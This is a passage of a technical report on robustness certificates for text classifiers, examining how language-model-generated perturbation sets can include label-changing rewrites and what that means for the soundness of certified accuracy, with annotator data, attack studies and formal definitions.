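# Meaning-changing rewrites in learned perturbation sets and the soundness of robustness certificates for text

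## Background: text classifiers, certificates and sets of rewrites

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort news articles by topic or mark film reviews as positive or negative. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's label for a given text stays the same under every rewrite in a specified set. The first certificates for neural text classifiers, published in 2019, covered rewrites that followed simple rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Some researchers now generate the rewrites with a language model. This adds natural variety, but some of the rewrites change the meaning of the original.

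Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its words or the whole sentence. It then computes a score for each label from the embedding and outputs the label with the highest score. Below, x is a text and f(x) is the label the classifier gives it.

Swapping words for similar ones can sharply reduce these classifiers' accuracy. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked a film-review classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, in this way, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. Smaller networks can do worse, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report in *S-GBT* that a conventionally trained one kept the right label on 0.6% of the reviews it had classified correctly before a word-swapping attack.

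### What a certificate proves

Developers can train a classifier on attacked texts and then attack it again, but even if the second attack fails, a better search may still succeed. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) give the example of a short sentence from a review, "you 've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 variants when typos can replace a character with one nearby on the keyboard. A computer can check that many one by one, but the number grows exponentially with the number of changes allowed, so a certificate has to cover all the variants without listing them.

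It also needs a boundary. A classifier whose label survived every conceivable rewrite would give all texts the same label and be useless. So whoever issues a certificate first fixes a perturbation set S(x), the collection of altered versions of x over which the proof will run. Each altered version is a member of the set. The certificate is then a proof of this statement:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } S(x).$$

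The statement only compares the classifier's outputs with each other, so a classifier that mislabels x can still have a certificate for x. Ye and colleagues and Bouri and colleagues therefore also require the label to be correct, f(x') = f(x) = y, where y is the true label of the source text x. The usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate. Ye and colleagues applied their method to BERT and reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on film reviews, over all combinations of synonym swaps that their synonym table allowed.

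A certified accuracy means little without its set S(x), because a larger set makes the condition harder to meet, and certified accuracy for typos doesn't measure robustness to synonyms. It is also easy to confuse with accuracy under attack, which counts the texts that the model still classifies correctly after a particular search for adversarial rewrites. Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for their method on a topic-classification task, but this figure is accuracy under one attack, measured on 1,000 texts that the model had classified correctly. Certified accuracy on the same texts and the same set could be lower than this, but not higher.

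### Deterministic and statistical certificates

Deterministic certificates carry guaranteed bounds through the network. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues enclose the embeddings of all sentences that differ from x by one permitted change in a shape, then enlarge it until it also contains the sentences with several changes. They compute the smallest and largest value that each unit in the network's first layer can take for points in that shape. They use these ranges to compute the ranges for the next layer, and repeat this up to the scores. If the lowest possible score of the current label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, none of the enclosed sentences can change the label. Bouri and colleagues instead cap the first and second derivatives of the network's output, which limits how far a score can move when the embedding moves by a given amount.

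Bounds of this kind never certify a text falsely, but they miss many texts that are robust. Exact solvers miss fewer but take more computing time. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of tool on the same classifier of medical questions and the same sets. The bounding tool ERAN proved the classifier robust on 57.36% of the sets, and the exact solver Marabou did so for 82.24%.

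Statistical certificates rest on random sampling, and the standard technique is randomized smoothing. The developer wraps the classifier in a vote. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete each word of the text at random with a fixed probability p, classify what remains, repeat this thousands of times and take the most frequent label as the prediction. Suppose p is 0.9 and an attacker changes one word. In nine samples out of ten the changed word disappears anyway, and the original and the altered text leave the same kind of remnant behind. The vote can therefore shift only so far per edit. If the winning label has at least a share μ₁ of the vote and the runner-up at most μ₂, the prediction holds for every text within r edits, where

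$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p} \frac{2 - (\mu_1 - \mu_2)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

With p = 0.9 and a vote of 0.95 to 0.05, the fraction is 0.55 and r is 5. A closer vote of 0.75 to 0.25 lowers r to 2.

The shares μ₁ and μ₂ are estimated from a finite sample (4,000 draws per text in the *CERT-ED* experiments, at 95% confidence), so a statistical certificate holds only with high probability. It applies to the voting classifier, not to the network inside it. Among newer variants that change the sampling, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of words from longer texts, and *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version for large language models that masks some words and replaces them with similar ones. The sampled texts are used only for the proof and need not belong to S(x), and sampling by deletion alone is enough to certify a classifier against insertions and substitutions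 as well.

In both families, the proof takes the set S(x) as given, and no step of it checks what the members of the set mean.

### Hand-written sets and learned sets

Most published certificates for text use a set defined by a rule. For a synonym set, Bouri and colleagues take up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space and let all the words of a text change at once. The set for a twenty-word sentence then has up to 9²⁰ members, about 10¹⁹. The other common rule limits edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. One spam message in the *CERT-ED* paper has a certified radius of 3 edits, so the certificate covers an attack that inserted two words. For the paper's longest texts, which are satirical and genuine news articles, the median radius is 8 and the median set size is more than 10⁵⁴ texts.

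Anyone can check whether a text belongs to a set defined by a rule, but membership does not guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. Ye and colleagues write that all members of a synonym set are "expected" to mean the same to human readers, which is an assumption about the synonym table. For edit distance, that assumption is doubtful because one edit can insert "not", a word that Huang, Marchant and colleagues note can matter to the sentiment of a review. The *AdaptDel* paper lists as a limitation that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning.

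Rules are also narrow, which is the main reason people want an alternative. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" ask a chatbot the same question, but no synonym table can turn one into the other, and an edit radius large enough to connect them would admit almost any short sentence. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues state that their specification does not cover paraphrases. A certificate over typos and synonyms therefore leaves out much of the variation a deployed classifier will encounter.

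Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, addressed the same complaint for images. Real changes, such as a shift in lighting, did not fit the narrow mathematical sets that researchers usually studied, so Wong and Kolter trained a model on examples of the changes and used it to define the set. The model takes an image x and a short list of control numbers and produces an altered image. S(x) is the set of all images it can produce from x while the control numbers stay within a limit. A model used this way is called a generator, and the set it defines is called a learned perturbation set.

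For text, the generator can be a paraphrase model, the decoder of an autoencoder or a language model with a prompt. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot model, to rephrase a sentence five times. They added rewrites from simpler rules, drew a box in embedding space around the source sentence and its rewrites, and tried to prove that the classifier gives the whole box one label. A certificate for the box covers all of these rewrites and any other sentence whose embedding falls inside it. Bouri and colleagues prefer word swaps to paraphrases in perturbation sets, partly because they think paraphrase attacks often change the meaning of the text.

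### The correct label and the robot question

Whether a change in meaning matters depends on the task. The correct label O(x) is the label that competent human readers would give the text x under the task's instructions. The classifier's output, f(x), may differ from O(x).

A rewrite can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. For example, Vicuna rephrased "How long will I be contagious?" as "How many years will I be contagious?" The rewrite adds the presupposition that the illness lasts for years, but the correct label stays the same for a filter that only has to recognise medical questions. If a rewrite changes a film review from "I would watch it again" to "I would never watch it again", the correct label changes from positive to negative. Both rewrites are meaning-changing members of their sets, but only the film review rewrite is an invalid member, meaning a member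 whose correct label differs from that of the source text.

A small change in meaning can change a text's correct label. Casadio and colleagues had two annotators rate rewrites for similarity of meaning and, separately, for whether the label still fitted. One source text, about computers that can feel emotions, ends "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" Its rewrite ends "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as close in meaning but judged that the label had changed, because "you" in the source refers to the chatbot that receives the message, while "it" in the rewrite refers to computers in general.

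That pair comes from the task used as the running example from here on. A chatbot has a filter that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected 6,800 utterances for this purpose, partly in response to a 2018 California law against bots that mislead people about their artificial identity in sales or elections. They labelled 2,720 utterances as positive, meaning that the system should say it is not human, and 3,400 as negative. They put the remaining 680 in a third class, where it is unclear whether saying so would be appropriate.

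The labelling guide for these data draws fine distinctions among more than 35 categories of utterance. Gros and colleagues count "are you a nice person?" as positive but "are you a nice robot?" as unclear, because the user may already know that it is a robot and be asking whether it is nice. Casadio and colleagues use the same data but merge the unclear class into the positive one, because they hold that a missed question does more harm than a needless disclosure. This gives the two sentences the same label, whereas the original instructions gave them different ones. The correct label therefore depends on the labelling instructions, and some texts will have no clear label even under a given set of instructions. It is safer to count those texts separately than to force them into either class.

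The source sentence of the running example is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" (the typing error is in the original). Its correct label is positive because of its last three words. Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rewrite asks whether the listener enjoys conversation and drops the question about being human, so its correct label is negative. If this rewrite is a member of S(x) and the classifier correctly labels the source as positive, a certificate guarantees that the classifier also labels the rewrite as positive, which is the wrong label. The problem is to establish how often generated sets contain such members and how useful a certificate over those sets still is.

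## How meaning-changing rewrites enter a generated set, and how often

A generator learns from examples of acceptable changes. Its training rewards it for reproducing those changes but does little to prevent it from making others. Wong and Kolter's definition of learned perturbation sets for images already has this gap, and the methods for text inherit it.

### What the definition leaves out

Wong and Kolter train their generator g on pairs (x, x̃), where x is an image and x̃ is a real altered version of it, for instance a photograph of the same room under different lighting. If z is the vector of control numbers, the perturbation set is

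$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, so that z stays inside a ball of radius ε. A random z from the ball gives a random member, so the same model also defines a probability distribution over altered images.

Wong and Kolter propose two properties that a good set should have. A set has the *necessary subset* property for a pair (x, x̃) if at least one member comes close to the real alteration:

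$$d(x', \tilde{x}) \le \delta \quad \text{for some } x' \text{ in } S(x).$$

Here d is a distance, such as the mean squared difference between pixels, and δ is a tolerance. The *sufficient likelihood* property concerns the random version and requires the likelihood of x̃, averaged over random draws of z, to exceed a chosen threshold.

Both properties concern only whether the set reaches x̃. Adding members can never break the necessary subset property, and a set of all possible images would satisfy it with zero error. The likelihood property discourages extra members, but only weakly, because probability assigned to them is lost to the real alterations. Replacing a fifth of a perfect generator's draws with arbitrary images lowers the likelihood of each real alteration by at most a fifth. If only one draw in a million is arbitrary, the drop is too small to measure, yet a certificate covers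 every member, however improbable.

The paper's theorems have the same limit. Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to compress the difference between x and x̃ into z and to reproduce the change from z. They prove that good enough training gives the model both properties, but the bounds apply to real pairs and do not restrict the other members of the set. Wong and Kolter also chose ε for coverage. For a set of common image corruptions such as fog and blur, they used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the vectors that the model assigned to real corrupted images.

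This does limited damage for photographs. One of their data sets shows a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions each, and changing the lighting doesn't change which objects are in a scene. A blend of two lighting conditions is usually another plausible lighting condition, and an image whose pixels differ slightly from those of a valid image looks much like it. But a sentence can differ from a valid rewrite by the single word "not", so a member of a text set can lie within a small distance δ of a good rewrite and still need the opposite label.

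Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a decoder that generates a small picture of a road from two numbers, a vehicle's distance from the lane marking and its angle to the marking. They then tried to prove that a second network can use the picture to estimate the distance to within 0.25 metres. The correct distance is one of the decoder's inputs, so nobody has to label the pictures. The guarantee holds "modulo the learned decoder", meaning it assumes that the pictures match the numbers. A sentence generator that took the correct label as an input would have the same advantage if its sentences always matched the label, but only human readers could confirm that they did.

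What a certificate for text needs, and what neither of Wong and Kolter's properties supplies, is a condition on all the members:

$$O(x') = O(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } S(x).$$

No one can check this for a large set, but we can measure a weaker quantity, the invalid fraction q. It is the probability that a single member drawn by the generator for a random source text is invalid.

### Neighbourhoods in a sentence autoencoder

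The closest text counterpart of Wong and Kolter's construction uses a sentence autoencoder. Its encoder turns a sentence into a vector, and its decoder turns vectors back into sentences. Decoding points near a sentence's vector produces similar sentences.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea for attack, not certification. It targets models that take an image and a question, such as what a girl in the picture might be using to eat her dessert, and mark the matching region of the image. SPARTA encodes the question with SONAR, a billion-parameter autoencoder, and draws 32 vectors from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the resulting vector. It decodes each one into a new question, gives that question to the target model and measures how far the marked region departs from the correct one. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the vectors that caused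 the largest errors, and repeats the whole process up to a hundred times. A penalty keeps the centre near the original vector.

That penalty protects meaning only as far as distance between vectors tracks meaning, and Zinkovich and colleagues measured several ways in which it doesn't. One coordinate of a SONAR vector correlates almost perfectly with sentence length (−0.956), so a long and a short paraphrase of the same question can lie further apart than their meanings justify. Groups of paraphrases also separate less cleanly as sentences get longer. The decoder does not always return the original sentence either. SONAR's reconstructions scored 0.72 on a standard measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, so the text can change before anyone moves the vector. Zinkovich and colleagues state that neither their method nor its rivals guarantee valid paraphrases.

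Because a bell curve extends indefinitely, a developer would have to cut the distribution off at some radius to build a certificate on such a neighbourhood, as Wong and Kolter do. The set would then contain the decoder's output for every point within that radius, including points that nobody has decoded.

### A box around the rewrites

Casadio and colleagues work in the other direction, from the rewrites to the region around them. In their main experiment each source sentence gets 16 rewrites, a mixture of typing errors, word-level edits and paraphrases by Vicuna. An embedding model turns the source and the rewrites into 17 vectors. For each coordinate j, the smallest value among the 17 is aⱼ and the largest is bⱼ. The region is the box

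$$H(x) = \{\, e : a_j \le e_j \le b_j \text{ for every coordinate } j \,\},$$

which mathematicians call a hyper-rectangle. Before computing the limits, Casadio and colleagues rotate the axes so that the boxes fit more tightly. They also train the classifier on the hardest points they can find inside the boxes before they run the verifier.

No one can list all the texts whose embeddings fall inside such a box, because no procedure recovers a sentence from a point. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence. These points make the proof harder but cannot make the certificate wrong about any actual text. Texts with a different meaning can end up in the box because of the generator, the shape of the box or the embedding.

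**The generator writes an invalid rewrite.** The box then contains it by construction. Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation would enter the set around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" this way. The prompt to Vicuna contained only "Rephrase this sentence 5 times" and the text. It did not mention the chatbot filter, so nothing in it indicated that "are you one" mattered more than the rest. It also called the text a "sentence", although the source has two.

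Casadio and colleagues sort Vicuna's typical errors on medical questions into a few types. Some rewrites make sense phrase by phrase but are odd as a whole. For example, "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" became "Do you have a good chance of kicking the bucket while snoozing?" Others add content. One user asked why skipping food brings on headaches, and the rewritten question included low blood sugar as the cause. Vicuna also took figures of speech literally, turning "Where did my period go??" into a request for help finding a lost object. It rewrote the query "Hair loss!" as mock-Elizabethan verse, including "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!" Competent readers could disagree about whether that verse is still a medical query.

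**The box includes the space between rewrites.** Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, with the source at (0, 0) and its single rewrite at (3, 3). The box would also contain the corner (3, 0), which is 3 units away from both. A sentence that embeds there shares one coordinate with each of them and may mean something that neither means. The classifier in these experiments takes 30 numbers as input, and a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, though it is drawn around only 17 chosen sentences. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, is tighter, but the number of steps needed to compute it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For 17 points in 30 dimensions that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, so Casadio and colleagues use boxes.

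An invalid rewrite makes this worse because it can be the extreme point in several coordinates at once. The box then extends to include it, along with neighbours that none of the valid rewrites would have brought in.

**Embedding errors can put a sentence with a different meaning among the rewrites.** Embedding models learn from data which sentences are similar, and they make mistakes. Casadio and colleagues found "You a chump", a shortened form of the insult "Are you a chump?", inside boxes for robot questions. Its wording is close to "Are you a chatbot?", but its correct label is different. Similarity scores also vary between embedding models. Casadio and colleagues compared Vicuna's 12,223 rewrites of positive robot questions with their sources under three models, and 67%, 79% and 82% of the pairs scored above the same threshold. For at least two of these models, that threshold is therefore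 a poor guide to whether a rewrite is close enough in meaning to its source.

It can be hard to tell whether an unwanted sentence is in the box because of the box's shape or because of the embedding, but distances can help. If the sentence lies closer to the source than many good rewrites do, the embedding has misplaced it, and a tighter shape would hardly help. If it lies far from all the good rewrites, the box extends too far. Developers who know of an unwanted sentence can cut it out. Casadio and colleagues describe an algorithm that moves one side of the box just past the sentence, choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted sentences. They warn that close variants of the unwanted sentence may stay inside. Unwanted sentences that nobody has thought of also stay inside.

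A developer who certifies a finite list of rewrites one by one avoids the problems of the box and the embedding, but still faces the generator's errors. These errors are the easiest to count because people can read the rewrites.

### What two annotators found

Casadio and colleagues drew 50 Vicuna rewrites at random from each of their two data sets, the robot questions and the medical queries. They added 190 rewrites made by rules such as swapping letters, deleting words and changing verb tenses, for a total of 290 source-rewrite pairs. Two annotators, A1 and A2, read every pair. They rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3, and judged whether the positive label was correct for the rewrite. The table gives their label judgements as counts, converted from the published percentages.

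| Rewrites | Annotator | Label correct | Label incorrect | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, Vicuna (50) | A1 | 39 (78%) | 10 (20%) | 1 (2%) |
| | A2 | 35 (70%) | 12 (24%) | 3 (6%) |
| Robot questions, rules (110) | A1 | 97 (88%) | 1 (1%) | 12 (11%) |
| | A2 | 94 (85%) | 5 (5%) | 11 (10%) |
| Medical queries, Vicuna (50) | A1 | 44 (88%) | 2 (4%) | 4 (8%) |
| | A2 | 37 (74%) | 0 (0%) | 13 (26%) |
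| Medical queries, rules (80) | A1 | 72 (90%) | 0 (0%) | 8 (10%) |
| | A2 | 78 (98%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (3%) |

On the robot questions, both annotators rejected the label for at least a fifth of Vicuna's rewrites and at most a twentieth of the rule-based ones. Checking grammar would not have revealed this problem. A1 rated 96% of Vicuna's robot questions perfectly grammatical and A2 rated 98%, while the rule-based rewrites, which contained typing errors and scrambled words, scored much lower.

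The medical figures are far lower, even though Vicuna changed the meaning about equally often in both data sets. A1 put 26% of the robot rewrites and 26% of the medical rewrites in the lower half of the four-point scale of meaning, and for A2 the shares were 24% and 30%. A change in meaning usually made the label wrong for a robot question but rarely did for a medical query. "Medical query" is a broad class, so a question about headaches that turns into one about blood sugar still belongs to it, whereas a robot question must still ask whether the listener is a machine. The medical data also come with grades of risk, from non-serious to critical, which Casadio and colleagues merged into one class. They expect that invented content would do more harm to those finer labels. An invalid fraction therefore depends on both the generator and the task, and a developer can't assume that a fraction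 measured on one task holds for another.

The two annotators often disagreed about individual rewrites. Casadio and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.29 for the label judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 for grammar and a moderate level for meaning. The 0.29 covers all 290 pairs, not just Vicuna's 100. It may exaggerate the disagreement, because when nearly all answers are "correct", a few mismatches are enough to produce a low correlation. The annotators also recorded "correct" as 1, "incorrect" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. If the calculation treated these codes as quantities, it counted "unsure" as further from "correct" than "incorrect".

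Even so, the disagreement limits what the counts can support. A1 rejected 10 of the 50 robot rewrites and A2 rejected 12, but the totals don't show how many of these were the same. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 10, so between 12 and 22 rewrites (24% to 44% of the sample) were rejected by at least one annotator. For the medical rewrites, A2 was unsure about 13 of 50 (last column). Counting those as invalid would raise A2's rate from 0% to 26%.

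The annotators judged the label of each rewrite without relabelling the source, so a doubtful source label could lead them to mark a faithful rewrite "incorrect". The robot data contain such labels, because Casadio and colleagues had merged the 680 utterances of the unclear class into the positive class, and these make up a fifth of the merged class. The rule-based rewrites offer a rough check, because they come from the same data and carry the same doubtful labels. Annotators marked only 1% and 5% of them "incorrect". Doubtful source labels can therefore explain a few points of Vicuna's 20% and 24%, and most of the rest probably comes from Vicuna's rewriting.

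The question was about the positive label, so the counts also leave out drift in the opposite direction, where harmless small talk turns into a question about being human. The annotators also did not read any output from Polyjuice, an older generator that Casadio and colleagues used for the medical sets in their comparison of ERAN and Marabou. Polyjuice is a counterfactual generator, which can by design negate a sentence or change its content. The number of invalid rewrites in the medical sets is unknown.

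With 50 rewrites per data set, the margins of error are wide. Still, this is the only human check discussed here in which the rewrites were randomly sampled from a generator's output, people were asked about the label, and the rewrites were used in a certificate.

### Why the outputs of attacks give other rates

Studies of adversarial attacks report much higher rates of failure. An attack searches for a rewrite that changes a classifier's label but would not change a human reader's. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) lists the constraints such a rewrite must satisfy, including preserving meaning and adding no grammatical errors. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) cites that paper's human evaluation and one other for the finding that attack outputs often violate both of these constraints.

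To find out why, Chiang and Lee examined all 26,600 words replaced in 4,140 successful outputs of PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense the original word had in its sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. For instance, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" under "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". Most of the remaining replacements were other forms of the same word.

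This count cannot be converted into an invalid fraction. It covers single words, a program assigned their senses, and the task was to sort news into four topics. Three quarters of the words can be wrong while nearly all the labels stay right, because an article about a football match is still about sport when "urge" replaces "recommend", even if it reads badly.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation in which human readers judged whole texts. BeamAttack replaces or deletes words until a misinformation classifier changes its label, and it takes the replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. The readers found that 7% of its outputs preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. An automatic similarity score did not reflect this, averaging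 0.84 out of 1 on the same data set against the classifier that most of the outputs targeted. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the blank-filling model is the cause, because it chooses words that fit the context, and these can include antonyms.

In a similar check for the SPARTA study, Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 attack outputs by hand, from their own method and its rivals, and then tested how well language models could identify the valid paraphrases. They report the results as percentages, which are consistent with only one number of valid paraphrases, 111 of the 310 (36%). Their standard was stricter than requiring the label to stay the same, since a paraphrase failed if it changed even a capital letter or the final punctuation mark.

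None of these numbers estimates q, because an attack keeps rewrites that made the classifier change its label, rather than a random sample. A rewrite that deserves a different label is likely to be among them, and the attack counts it as a success even though the classifier was right to change.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the generator produces one rewrite and the attack keeps it only if the classifier's label changes. Let u be the probability of a change when the rewrite is invalid, and v the probability when it is valid. Leaving unclear texts aside, the share of invalid rewrites among those that the attack keeps is

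$$\frac{q\,u}{q\,u + (1-q)\,v}.$$

If q = 5% and the classifier detects 80% of the real changes (u = 0.8) but wrongly reacts to 4% of the harmless rewrites (v = 0.04), then meaning-changing rewrites make up 51% of those it reacts to, ten times their rate among random draws. If it wrongly reacts to only 1% of the harmless rewrites, the share rises to 81%, although the generator is the same. An attack on a robust classifier can find little except rewrites that have truly changed the label. This could partly explain BeamAttack's 7%, because 96% of the outputs that people read had been aimed at a classifier trained to resist attacks.

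The share can also fall below the true rate. If a classifier rarely responds to real changes in meaning, with u = 0.02 and v = 0.04, the share is 2.6%, about half the true rate. Many attacks also discard candidates with low similarity scores, which removes some invalid rewrites before they reach the classifier. Real attacks are more selective than this model, since they search for the target's weak points over many steps. Estimating q from an attack's rate requires u and v for that attack, which the studies above do not report.

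Chiang and Lee examined one collection that comes closer to unselected output. At each position that another attack, TextFooler, had changed, they took the 30 best replacements from each of three common tools and classified them all, before any attack had chosen among them. Nearest neighbours in an embedding space meant to bring synonyms together included on average 0.22 true synonyms out of 30, about 1.01 synonyms of another sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. A blank-filling model supplied on average 0.08 true synonyms and 0.06 antonyms. On average, more than 27 words in each list had no such relation in WordNet, and Chiang and Lee describe these words as mostly unrelated to the original. WordNet misses some good substitutes, so the true share of good substitutes is somewhat higher. But selection clearly doesn't explain all of the poor quality of attack outputs, since the candidates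 are poor before selection. Hand-written synonym sets may have the same problem, because some of them use the same kind of embedding neighbours, though usually fewer than 30 per word.

### Newer rewriters

Vicuna-13b dates from 2023, and current language models follow instructions far better. A brief literature search found no human-checked rate, comparable to the Vicuna counts, for how often a rewriter from 2025 or 2026 keeps the correct label, although one may exist.

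The nearest figures come from studies in which one language model judged another's paraphrases. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), Claude paraphrased 250 tweet profiles. GPT-4.1 judged that 244 kept their meaning and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that 230 did, giving failure rates of 2.4% and 8%. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) paraphrased the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. GPT-5.1 judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original in 98 of 100 cases from science, 93 of 100 from mathematics and 92 of 100 from logic.

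These rates are much better than Vicuna's, and part of the improvement is probably real. But they measure preserved meaning, not preserved labels, and the two were only loosely connected in the Vicuna data. The judges may also be unreliable. When Zinkovich and colleagues simply told the language model Qwen3-32B to recognise paraphrases, it accepted roughly 220 of their 310 pairs, twice as many as the human annotators did, and the annotators had rejected more than half of the pairs it accepted. Those pairs came from attacks and the annotators applied a strict standard, so the error would be smaller on ordinary paraphrases, but nobody has measured how much smaller for the judges in the two 2026 studies.

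Better models may also introduce new errors. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences whose sensitivity experts had rated, then had other models classify the results. One of them, a LLaMA model, tended to class the paraphrases of taboo sentences as formal or polite. This is only weak evidence, because the study's overall comparison found no shift in sensitivity and its classifiers agreed poorly with the experts. If assistants do tone down what they rephrase, the problem would be serious for a filter for abusive messages, because a polite rewrite would remove the insult that determines the correct label. The paraphrase would be fluent and on the same topic as the source, but its correct label would be the opposite.

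## What a certificate proves when some members deserve another label

A perturbation set is contaminated if it has at least one invalid member. A certificate over a contaminated set proves that the classifier makes a mistake somewhere in that set. Suppose that the classifier labels the source text x correctly, that the certificate holds, and that some member x' has a different correct label from x. Then

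$$f(x') = f(x) = O(x) \neq O(x').$$

The first equality follows from the certificate, the second from the correct prediction on x, and the inequality from x' being an invalid member. The classifier must therefore be wrong on x', and we can conclude this without running it on x'. In the running example, x' is Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation.

If the classifier mislabels x, the second equality fails, but x itself is then an error. Whenever a contaminated set is certified, the classifier mislabels at least one text in it, because it gives the same label to texts that need different ones.

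The argument works only if the member has a clear label of its own. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes the same argument for images. It assigns a separate "garbage" value to inputs that people cannot label and doesn't count a classifier's answer on such an input as an error of this kind. Vicuna's mock-Elizabethan verse about hair loss would therefore prove nothing about a medical filter unless readers agreed that it was not a medical query.

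### Three claims about one certificate

A verification method is sound if whatever it declares guaranteed is true. Whether invalid members make a certificate unsound depends on which of these claims the certificate is supposed to support:

1. The classifier gives every member of S(x) the same label as x.
2. The classifier is correct on every member that has the same correct label as x.
3. The classifier is correct on every member.

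The proof establishes Claim 1. This claim does not depend on which labels are correct, so it holds regardless of what any member of the set means.

Claim 2 follows from claim 1 whenever the classifier is right about x. If a member x' keeps the label of x, then f(x') = f(x) = O(x) = O(x'). This derivation doesn't use invalid members, so the claim holds however many the set contains.

Claim 3 is false for every contaminated set. A developer who reports certified accuracy as "accuracy guaranteed under paraphrasing" is asserting claim 3 and must also assume that no member of the set changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues describe a handwritten-digit classifier with 87% certified accuracy. They accept the proof as mathematically correct but conclude that the classifier does not have 87% robust accuracy, because people gave many of the altered images a new label.

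*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) similarly distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is correct about the world. Claim 1 is computational, but Claims 2 and 3 are about correct labels, so a proof about the network alone can't establish them.

Claim 2 is still useful as a statement about a whole population of faithful rewrites, but it is hard to apply to a single message. When a user writes to the chatbot, the operator sees only the message. Even if the message belongs to some certified set, the operator would have to know whether it keeps the source's label, and an operator who knew that would already know the right answer.

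### How the claims match published definitions

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions of robustness in use. Each compares the prediction on an altered input with something different. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) discusses two of them under other names, in which "ball" means the set of inputs within a fixed number of changes of x. The definitions are given below in this report's notation.

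| Name in Diochnos and colleagues | The classifier fails at x if some member x' has | Name in Gourdeau |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) | – |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ O(x) | constant-in-the-ball |
| Error region | f(x') ≠ O(x') | exact-in-the-ball |

A classifier that never fails under the prediction-change definition satisfies claim 1, and one that never fails under the error-region definition satisfies claim 3. Certified accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, because it requires every member to receive the correct label of the source. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions agree wherever the classifier is right about x. If every member also keeps the source's label, all three definitions agree. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption about labels "truth proximity", and a contaminated set violates it.

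Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one of the three under which a failure always means a wrong answer. Gourdeau notes that researchers have studied it much less than the constant-in-the-ball definition. One practical reason is that the constant-in-the-ball definition requires only the label of x, which the data set already contains, while the error-region definition requires the correct label of every member, which for generated text means that people have to read each one.

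The constant-in-the-ball definition can rank a useless classifier above a perfect one. In one of Gourdeau's examples, translated here into text, a message is spam exactly when it contains three particular words. Each word appears in half of all messages, independently of the others, and S(x) allows one of these words to be added or removed. One message in eight has all three words, and removing any of them changes its correct label. Three in eight lack exactly one word, and adding it changes theirs. A classifier that follows the true rule changes its prediction in all these cases, so under this definition it fails at half of all messages. A classifier that always answers "not spam" fails only at the one message in eight that is spam. Gourdeau proves that the constant classifier fails less often than the true rule for every rule of this form, whatever the number of words. As the sets grow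 to include all possible inputs, the best classifier under constant-in-the-ball becomes a constant one, while under exact-in-the-ball it remains the true rule.

### A ceiling for perfect classifiers, and a floor for errors

The spam example is an extreme case of a general limit. Let c be the share of source texts whose sets are contaminated. If f equals O on every text, then on a contaminated set f(x') = O(x') ≠ O(x) = f(x) for some member, and no valid proof can show that the label stays constant. A perfect classifier therefore has a certified accuracy of at most

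$$1 - c.$$

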